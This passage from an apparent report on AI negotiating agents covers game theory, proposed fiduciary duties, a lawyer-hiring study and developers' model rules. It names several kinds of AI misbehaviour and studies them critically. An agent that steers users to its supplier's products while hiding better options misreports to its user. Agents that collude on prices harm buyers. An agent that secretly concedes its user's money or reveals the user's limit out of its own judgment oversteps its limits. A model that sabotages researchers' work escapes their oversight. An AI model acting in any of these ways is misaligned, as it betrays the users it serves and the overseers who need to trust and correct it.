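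DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what both would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to the default. In the example, both could agree to take the third slot whenever they would have missed each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding this step never lowers what a principal expects to get, provided the principal is certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.

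That result compares a program with the same program plus renegotiation. But a principal who knows about the fallback might also tell her assistant to bargain harder. With the third slot guaranteed, an assistant gets its principal at least 1 by insisting on its favourite and at most 1 by giving way. Both would then insist, and each principal would get 1. That is better than no meeting, but the first principal loses 2 if the assistants would otherwise have agreed on the first slot. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement is designed to avoid this by leaving the choice between daring and swerving unchanged.

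### What the guarantee assumes

The agreement is safe only if the players would make the same choices in the new game as in the old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if only the scale of the payoffs differs. Both assumptions are reasonable for a player who thinks only about the payoffs. A person might still be bolder when a crash means losing 2 than when it means losing 9. Language models may be less consistent than people, since rewording the description of a game can change how they play it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld did not test the agreement on people or language models.

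Each player must also believe that the other will keep their promises. In the example, the second player has to concede after writing "dare", and the first then has to pay 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that anyone can check afterwards whether the players did what they promised, so courts or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce such agreements. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal, in which principals jointly give their agents different goals from their own and then let the agents play, is harder to enforce. Each side would have to know that the other's agent was really pursuing the agreed goal, which again requires some way to see inside the agent.

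Finally, the example requires an outcome that is worth more in total than any the players would reach by themselves. In ordinary Chicken without the option to concede, every result except a crash is worth 6 in total. Among those results, one player can gain only if the other loses, so no scheme of payments between them can be a safe improvement. The same is true of the bike sale if only the price is negotiable. If the parties could also agree on something like early delivery, that might create extra value for them to share.

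Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players could otherwise bring in an outsider. They agree never to crash in reality, but if both write "dare", they pay the outsider 24 in total and end up with −9 each, as if they had crashed. Before playing, they sell the right to that payment and split the price. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3, so each player is 1/3 better off whatever happens. The outsider is making a bet and could lose money. The scheme requires that the players cannot raise the price by promising beforehand to behave recklessly.

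### How often such agreements exist

To see how common safe improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. A safe improvement of the kind used in the Chicken example existed in 46.3% of the games if the players could pay each other, and in 9.0% if they could not. Even with payments, agreeing on a single fixed result was a safe improvement in only 10.1% of games, so the more elaborate agreements make a deal possible in many more cases.

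However, in 71% of the games that had a safe improvement with payments, only one player could gain from it. The other would lose nothing but would have no reason to sign. The player who gains can't offer a fixed fee for a signature, because the fee would leave her worse off in at least one possible outcome, where her payoff doesn't rise. Loyal agents might then fail to reach an agreement that would harm neither user.

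In another 8% of all the games, both players could gain but preferred different improvements, so they would have to bargain over which to adopt. This is a smaller problem than the original one because they can fall back on the original game, but it can raise the same difficulty, since each may hold out for the improvement they prefer. Random games are also a poor guide to how often such opportunities arise in real negotiations.

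A safe improvement leaves no player worse off, but it can harm people outside the game. An enforceable pact between the two charger sellers to set their price at $18 would qualify, even though their buyers would pay more.

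## Duties to the user and duties to the other side in law, professions and developers' rules

Contracts, mediators and readable code can give even an agent that cares only about its own user a reason to cooperate. Another approach is to give agents rules to follow whether or not doing so benefits their users. Such rules could come from the law, from professional standards like those for lawyers, or from the companies that train the models.

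### A legal duty of loyalty

An agent may fail its user because the interests of the company that supplies it differ from the user's. Genasci Smith, Wu and King's policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Designing Loyalty* (2026), describes a hypothetical travel-booking agent that reserves a hotel affiliated with its supplier and doesn't mention cheaper hotels with better reviews. The brief also discusses Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other companies' websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect its recommendations. The brief shows that Amazon has a reason to make the agent steer users and that users could not tell if it did, but it does not show that the agent steers anyone.

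Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat companies that develop or deploy such agents as fiduciaries. A fiduciary has to put someone else's interests ahead of their own, as a lawyer does for a client. The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. It would cover only the tasks a user has delegated, and it would apply first in fields such as healthcare and finance, where similar duties already exist. Companies would have four obligations:

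- disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

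They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because users often don't see the options their agent rejected, and many lack the time or skill to judge what a company discloses. Lawsuits would not be enough either, because someone who pays $30 too much for a hotel room will probably never find out, and would be unlikely to sue if they did.

US law does not yet impose this duty. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the ordinary law of agency probably won't cover these companies, because it requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. Congress or a regulator would have to impose the duty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would set up a federal register of suppliers and forbid agents from benefiting their supplier at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

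A duty like this protects users from their own supplier, but it does not prevent the harm that two loyal agents can do to each other's users. Even if two companies met all four obligations, their agents would both defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. The duty might also rule out one remedy. If an agent follows Parfit's rule and contributes to a common pot when its user would do better if it held back, it is not acting in that user's best interests, so its supplier could be in breach. Remedies that use contracts or mediators would not cause this problem.

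The rule about data would stop a company whose model serves both the buyer and the seller from passing the buyer's limit to the seller's agent. But it would also make it harder for a platform to learn from past negotiations which combinations of agents work best, because the platform would need its users' consent.

At present, an agent uses the login details its user gave it, so it looks like the user to a bank or a shop. In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose technical standards that would let the other side of a deal check who the user is, which company runs the agent, and what the user has authorized. These checks would help the other side as well as the user, whose agent could more easily make promises that others believe.

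### When both sides hire a lawyer

Lawyers are a human precedent for loyal agents on opposite sides. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), tested whether hiring one is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They studied pay disputes between New Jersey's local governments and their police and fire workers from 1978 to 1995. When the two sides could not agree, each proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The table shows how often the employer won in 814 cases.

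| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer greatly helped a side whose opponent had none. When both sides had one, the employer won about as often as when neither did. In the 620 cases where Ashenfelter and colleagues could also account for the offers, a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They estimate that a union's lawyer raised the increase the arbitrator thought reasonable by 2.1 percentage points and an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.5.

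These shifts were worth much more than the lawyers cost. A permanent 1% raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per police officer over time. A union typically paid a lawyer about $5,000 per case, and an employer paid up to $15,000. In a town with 20 officers, if each percentage point were worth $2,500 per officer and either side's lawyer moved the award by 2 points, that shift would be worth $100,000 in total.

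| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | $0, $0 | −$100,000, +$95,000 |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | +$85,000, −$100,000 | −$15,000, −$5,000 |

Each cell shows how the two sides' results differ from the case where neither has a lawyer, with the employer's result first. Each side does better by hiring a lawyer, whatever the other does, but if both hire one, they pay $20,000 in total and the award stays the same.

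The two sides moved towards that outcome. Both had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases from 1990 to 1995, and by the end each side was hiring one about 90% of the time. Employers' lawyers did some good at first. Until 1983, the gap between the two sides' proposals was more than half a percentage point smaller when the employer had a lawyer, perhaps because lawyers talked employers out of unrealistic offers. That benefit later disappeared, and union lawyers never had a measurable effect of this kind.

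Lawyers weren't randomly assigned to cases, so they may have turned down weak ones. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in pay disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They also cite randomized studies of other kinds of cases, which tend to find that having a lawyer helps.

They found a similar pattern in older data on civil claims arbitrated in Pittsburgh. Plaintiffs won 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer, 82% when only the plaintiff had one, 24% when only the defendant did, and 65% when both did. A plaintiff's lawyer traditionally takes a third of the award, so a plaintiff who hired one against a defendant without a lawyer would keep only 55% of the claim, less than the 60% she could expect by representing herself. This is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because hiring a lawyer is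 not always best for her.

Both sides can still end up worse off. If a lawyer costs the defendant less than 17% of the claim, the defendant does better with one whether or not the plaintiff has one. The plaintiff then keeps 43% of the claim with a lawyer and 24% without, so she hires one too. If neither had hired a lawyer, she would have kept 60%, and the defendant would have paid slightly less and no legal fee.

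In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), Gilson and Mnookin responded to an early version of the New Jersey study and doubted that the choice was a true dilemma. If each side can see when the other hires a lawyer and can then hire one too, neither risks anything by waiting. In the 2013 version, Ashenfelter and colleagues argue that waiting is risky because a case can last a year or longer and a lawyer who starts early can do more. They could not test this because they did not know when each side had hired its lawyer.

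Delay matters much less with AI agents. Someone who finds that the other side has an agent can get one in minutes, often cheaply. If two ordinary agents cancel out each other's advantage, their users waste little money and may both save time. The New Jersey pattern seems more likely to recur where users pay for expensive extras, such as market data that mainly helps them get a larger share of the same deal.

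### How lawyers can help opponents cooperate

Gilson and Mnookin argue that lawyers can also help people cooperate when they don't trust each other. In their example, two people are in court over $100. Each can hand over all the relevant information or hide whatever hurts their case. Hiding it forces the other person to spend $15 to uncover part of it. After that expense, each gets $50 if both hand over everything and $35 if both hide information. If only one hides information, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15.

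This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a contract would not easily solve it, because each side may know the other is hiding something but be unable to prove it to a judge. Two people who will never meet in court again also have no relationship to protect.

Lawyers do have something to protect, because they will need new clients after this case ends. One with a reputation for fair dealing can charge more for it, and would lose that advantage by hiding documents for a client. The opposing lawyer will usually notice misconduct and can warn colleagues without having to prove it in court. Hiring a lawyer with this reputation is therefore a promise that the other side can believe, provided that three conditions hold:

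- Each client can see whom the other has hired before the case begins.
- A client whose opponent has chosen an aggressive lawyer can replace a cooperative one cheaply at that point.
- Replacing a lawyer later is expensive, because the new one has to learn the case.

Under the first two conditions, a client loses nothing by starting with a cooperative lawyer. If the opponent does the same, each client gets $50. If not, the client switches, and each gets the $35 they would have got anyway. The third condition discourages a client from waiting until the other side has been open and then switching to a lawyer who will hide things.

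Gilson and Mnookin say this can fail in two ways. Both lawyers may prolong a fight to earn more fees, or an important client may press a lawyer to cheat. For example, an accounting firm that failed to uncover a massive fraud at the insurer Equity Funding earned more than 40% of its revenue from that client. Larger firms can resist such pressure better, but they have to control their own staff.

Gilson and Mnookin's theory does not predict that cooperation will be common. They describe cooperative habits among some leading divorce lawyers in California, but also a widespread view that commercial litigators had become more hostile. Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, suspected that American litigators might be less cooperative than ever. Lawyers' duty of loyalty to their clients is not necessarily the cause. *The Case for Cooperation*, published by the Sedona Conference, a legal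 research institute, argues that candour between opposing lawyers is compatible with zealous work for a client.

AI developers have some advantages over lawyers here. A company whose model negotiates millions of times has a lot of reputation to lose and rarely depends on one customer. Users can also switch agents easily at the start. Unfortunately, they can switch just as easily partway through a negotiation, because a new agent can read the whole conversation in seconds. A platform could prevent this by making both sides keep the agents they began with. It would also have to show each side which agent the other was using, because they often can't tell from the conversation.

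Even then, people may learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing its model, because one user may tell the model to be fair while another tells it to bluff. A developer can build a reputation for fair dealing only if its models follow some rules that users cannot switch off.

### What developers require of their models

Anthropic trains its general-purpose Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, says Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party", but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". If the other party is an AI agent, including another copy of Claude, Claude should be courteous as long as the agent is too, and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent.

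The current online edition of *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This includes white lies, though Claude may withhold information. One reason given is similar to Gilson and Mnookin's point about reputation. Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

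The other side's interests count too, but not in the same way as the user's. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people Claude acts for from people whose interests it should merely give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Suppose Claude represents a buyer who would pay up to $80 for a bike. It could offer $55 and decline to reveal his limit, but it could not claim that his limit was $60. It would not have to raise its offer because the seller wanted more money, but if she had clearly misunderstood the terms, it should presumably explain them out of consideration for her.

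Anthropic acknowledges that Claude does not always live up to the constitution, and the constitution does not fully cover some of Anthropic's specialized models. Training can also work against the constitution. For example, business training made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI ties its models more closely to their instructions. Under an earlier version, quoted by the research organization Forethought in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and should "never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed". Where instructions are ambiguous, it should assume that the user has a weak preference for things like kindness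 and human flourishing, but even an implicit instruction to the contrary overrides that assumption.

OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with small edits, so these rules on goals have probably stayed the same. The rules imply that a counterparty's interests matter mainly to the extent that the user cares about them. A model can be kind to the other side because its user would probably want that, until the user indicates otherwise. Forethought does not discuss whether the Model Spec also forbids a model to mislead a counterparty.

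Honesty alone would not get two agents out of their dilemma. A low bid is an offer, not a false statement, and two agents can be honest without mentioning a trade that would have helped both users.

But honesty makes such losses easier to avoid. When a tenant's agent that never lies says the tenant cares more about an early move-in date than about the length of the lease, the landlord's agent can trust this and propose a trade. The tenant's agent still has to decide that it is safe to disclose the preference.

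### The case for looking beyond the user

Forethought wants developers to go further and give their models "proactive prosocial drives", meaning tendencies to do things that benefit other people, even if that makes them slightly less helpful to the user. Its human examples include a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash although it delays his journey, and a financial adviser who mentions to a client the option of leaving money to charity. The term covers good things a model does unprompted, so refusing harmful requests does not count. Each act might be minor, but Forethought expects the total benefit to be enormous as AI systems take on more of society's work.

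Forethought thinks that if a developer could ask all its users how its models should behave in every situation, including when someone else is using them, the users would want the models to favour "positive-sum actions over negative-sum actions". A user thinking only about her next purchase may want an agent that is entirely on her side, but she will also deal with other people's agents and be affected by deals she has no part in.

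Developers face a choice of this kind. A user who decides whether her agent will cooperate changes only that agent's move, while the other side's move stays the same, but a developer that trains a model chooses a policy for every agent that runs on it, and those agents will often meet each other. If all agents ran on one model and followed the same rule, one could never exploit another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the developer would choose between a payoff of 2 for everybody and a payoff of 1 for everybody.

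Real markets have several models. Suppose that a share *m* of the agents that a model meets are running on the same model. Each time it cooperates, its own user loses 1 and the counterparty gains 2. The counterparty is also one of the developer's users with probability *m*, so the average change for the developer's users as a group is

2*m* − 1

Cooperating with everyone is therefore better for the developer's users only if *m* is more than 1/2. If *m* is 0.8 and all other models defect, these users get 1.6 each on average, compared with 1 if their own model defected too. If *m* is 0.3, they get 0.6.

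A more selective policy has no such threshold. If the model cooperates only with agents it can identify as following the same rule, its users get 2 from those meetings and at least 1 from all others. Even with *m* at 0.3, they average at least 1.3. But this depends on reliable identification, and a partisan agent would have every reason to pretend to follow the rule.

None of this is a reason to bargain less hard over a fixed sum, because a concession there only moves money between users unless it saves the sale. It also doesn't justify letting competing sellers collude. The two charger sellers would like their agents to agree on $18, but buyers probably use AI too, and they would lose at least as much as the sellers gained. A poll of users would still leave out the interests of people who don't use AI.

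Users also probably wouldn't all agree. The argument is strongest for people who can expect to be on both sides of similar deals. A large landlord whose agent is always better than its tenants' agents might prefer partisan agents, because it expects to win most negotiations. Forethought's claim is more plausible about a typical user, or about users who don't yet know which side they will be on.

### Switching, influence and hidden generosity

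Developers of cooperative models could lose customers. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a user always gains by switching from an agent that cooperates with everyone to a partisan one, which is partly why selfish instructions took over in simulations of large groups. Forethought says that leading AI companies should uphold the norm despite competitive pressure, but this request gives them no new reason to comply.

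A developer would do better to choose kinds of cooperation that don't drive its users away. Against an agent that cooperates selectively, switching to a partisan agent lowers a user's payoff from 2 to 1. An agent known for honesty may also get better deals because others believe it, and if Gilson and Mnookin are right, some people will pay extra for such an agent.

The second worry is that a company that decides what is good for society could build in its own political opinions, or have its models turn people against regulating it. Forethought suggests that developers stick to uncontroversial drives, which would exclude anything about access to abortion, for example. It also suggests that they publish those drives and make them as easy as possible for outsiders to verify. One reader replied that no such drive is uncontroversial, because each is an ethical constraint. That seems too pessimistic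 about negotiation, where few people would mind an agent suggesting a term that leaves both sides better off. The objection is stronger against broader aims, such as making markets fairer, because people disagree about what the goal should be.

Users might also never find out what their agent's good intentions cost them. If an agent quietly pays a seller $10 more than necessary because the seller seems to need the money, its user is $10 poorer, just as if the agent's supplier had taken a secret commission. Forethought again proposes transparency, but Genasci Smith and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that disclosure is enough. Users who don't read the terms and can't see the offers their agent turned down won't notice its generosity either.

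Hidden generosity would also be hard to distinguish from a mistake. An agent that reveals its user's limit might be trying to help both sides, or it might have said too much. Forethought discusses a more serious version of this problem. If researchers caught a model sabotaging their work, they might not be able to tell whether it was seeking power or acting on a misguided idea of the public good. Forethought recommends using narrow rules instead of broad goals, and ranking those rules below prohibitions on deception and sabotage.

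A narrow rule for negotiation could require an agent never to deceive the other side and to look for terms that help the other side without leaving its own user worse off. The agent could propose trading an early move-in date for a longer lease, suggest a binding contract, or agree to let a neutral intermediary improve a finished deal. It would not accept a worse price out of sympathy or reveal something its user had told it to keep secret. The supplier could explain this rule to a user in two sentences, and looking for joint gains would be compatible with a duty of loyalty.

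The ban on deception leaves users worse off when a bluff would have worked. Users who want an agent that will lie for them might choose a different one. Users would lose less if the law or most developers imposed the same ban, because each user would then also be safe from other people's bluffs.

The narrow rule would still let two agents defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. This matters most when the dilemma is over private information that nobody can check, because contracts and mediators help little there. An agent with a broader drive to cooperate would leave its user better off if the other agent had the same drive, and worse off if it did not. A supplier could let users choose by having the agent ask at the start whether it may share their priorities with an agent that offers to do the same. Users who lost out would at least have knowingly accepted the risk, as clients do when they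 hire a cooperative lawyer.
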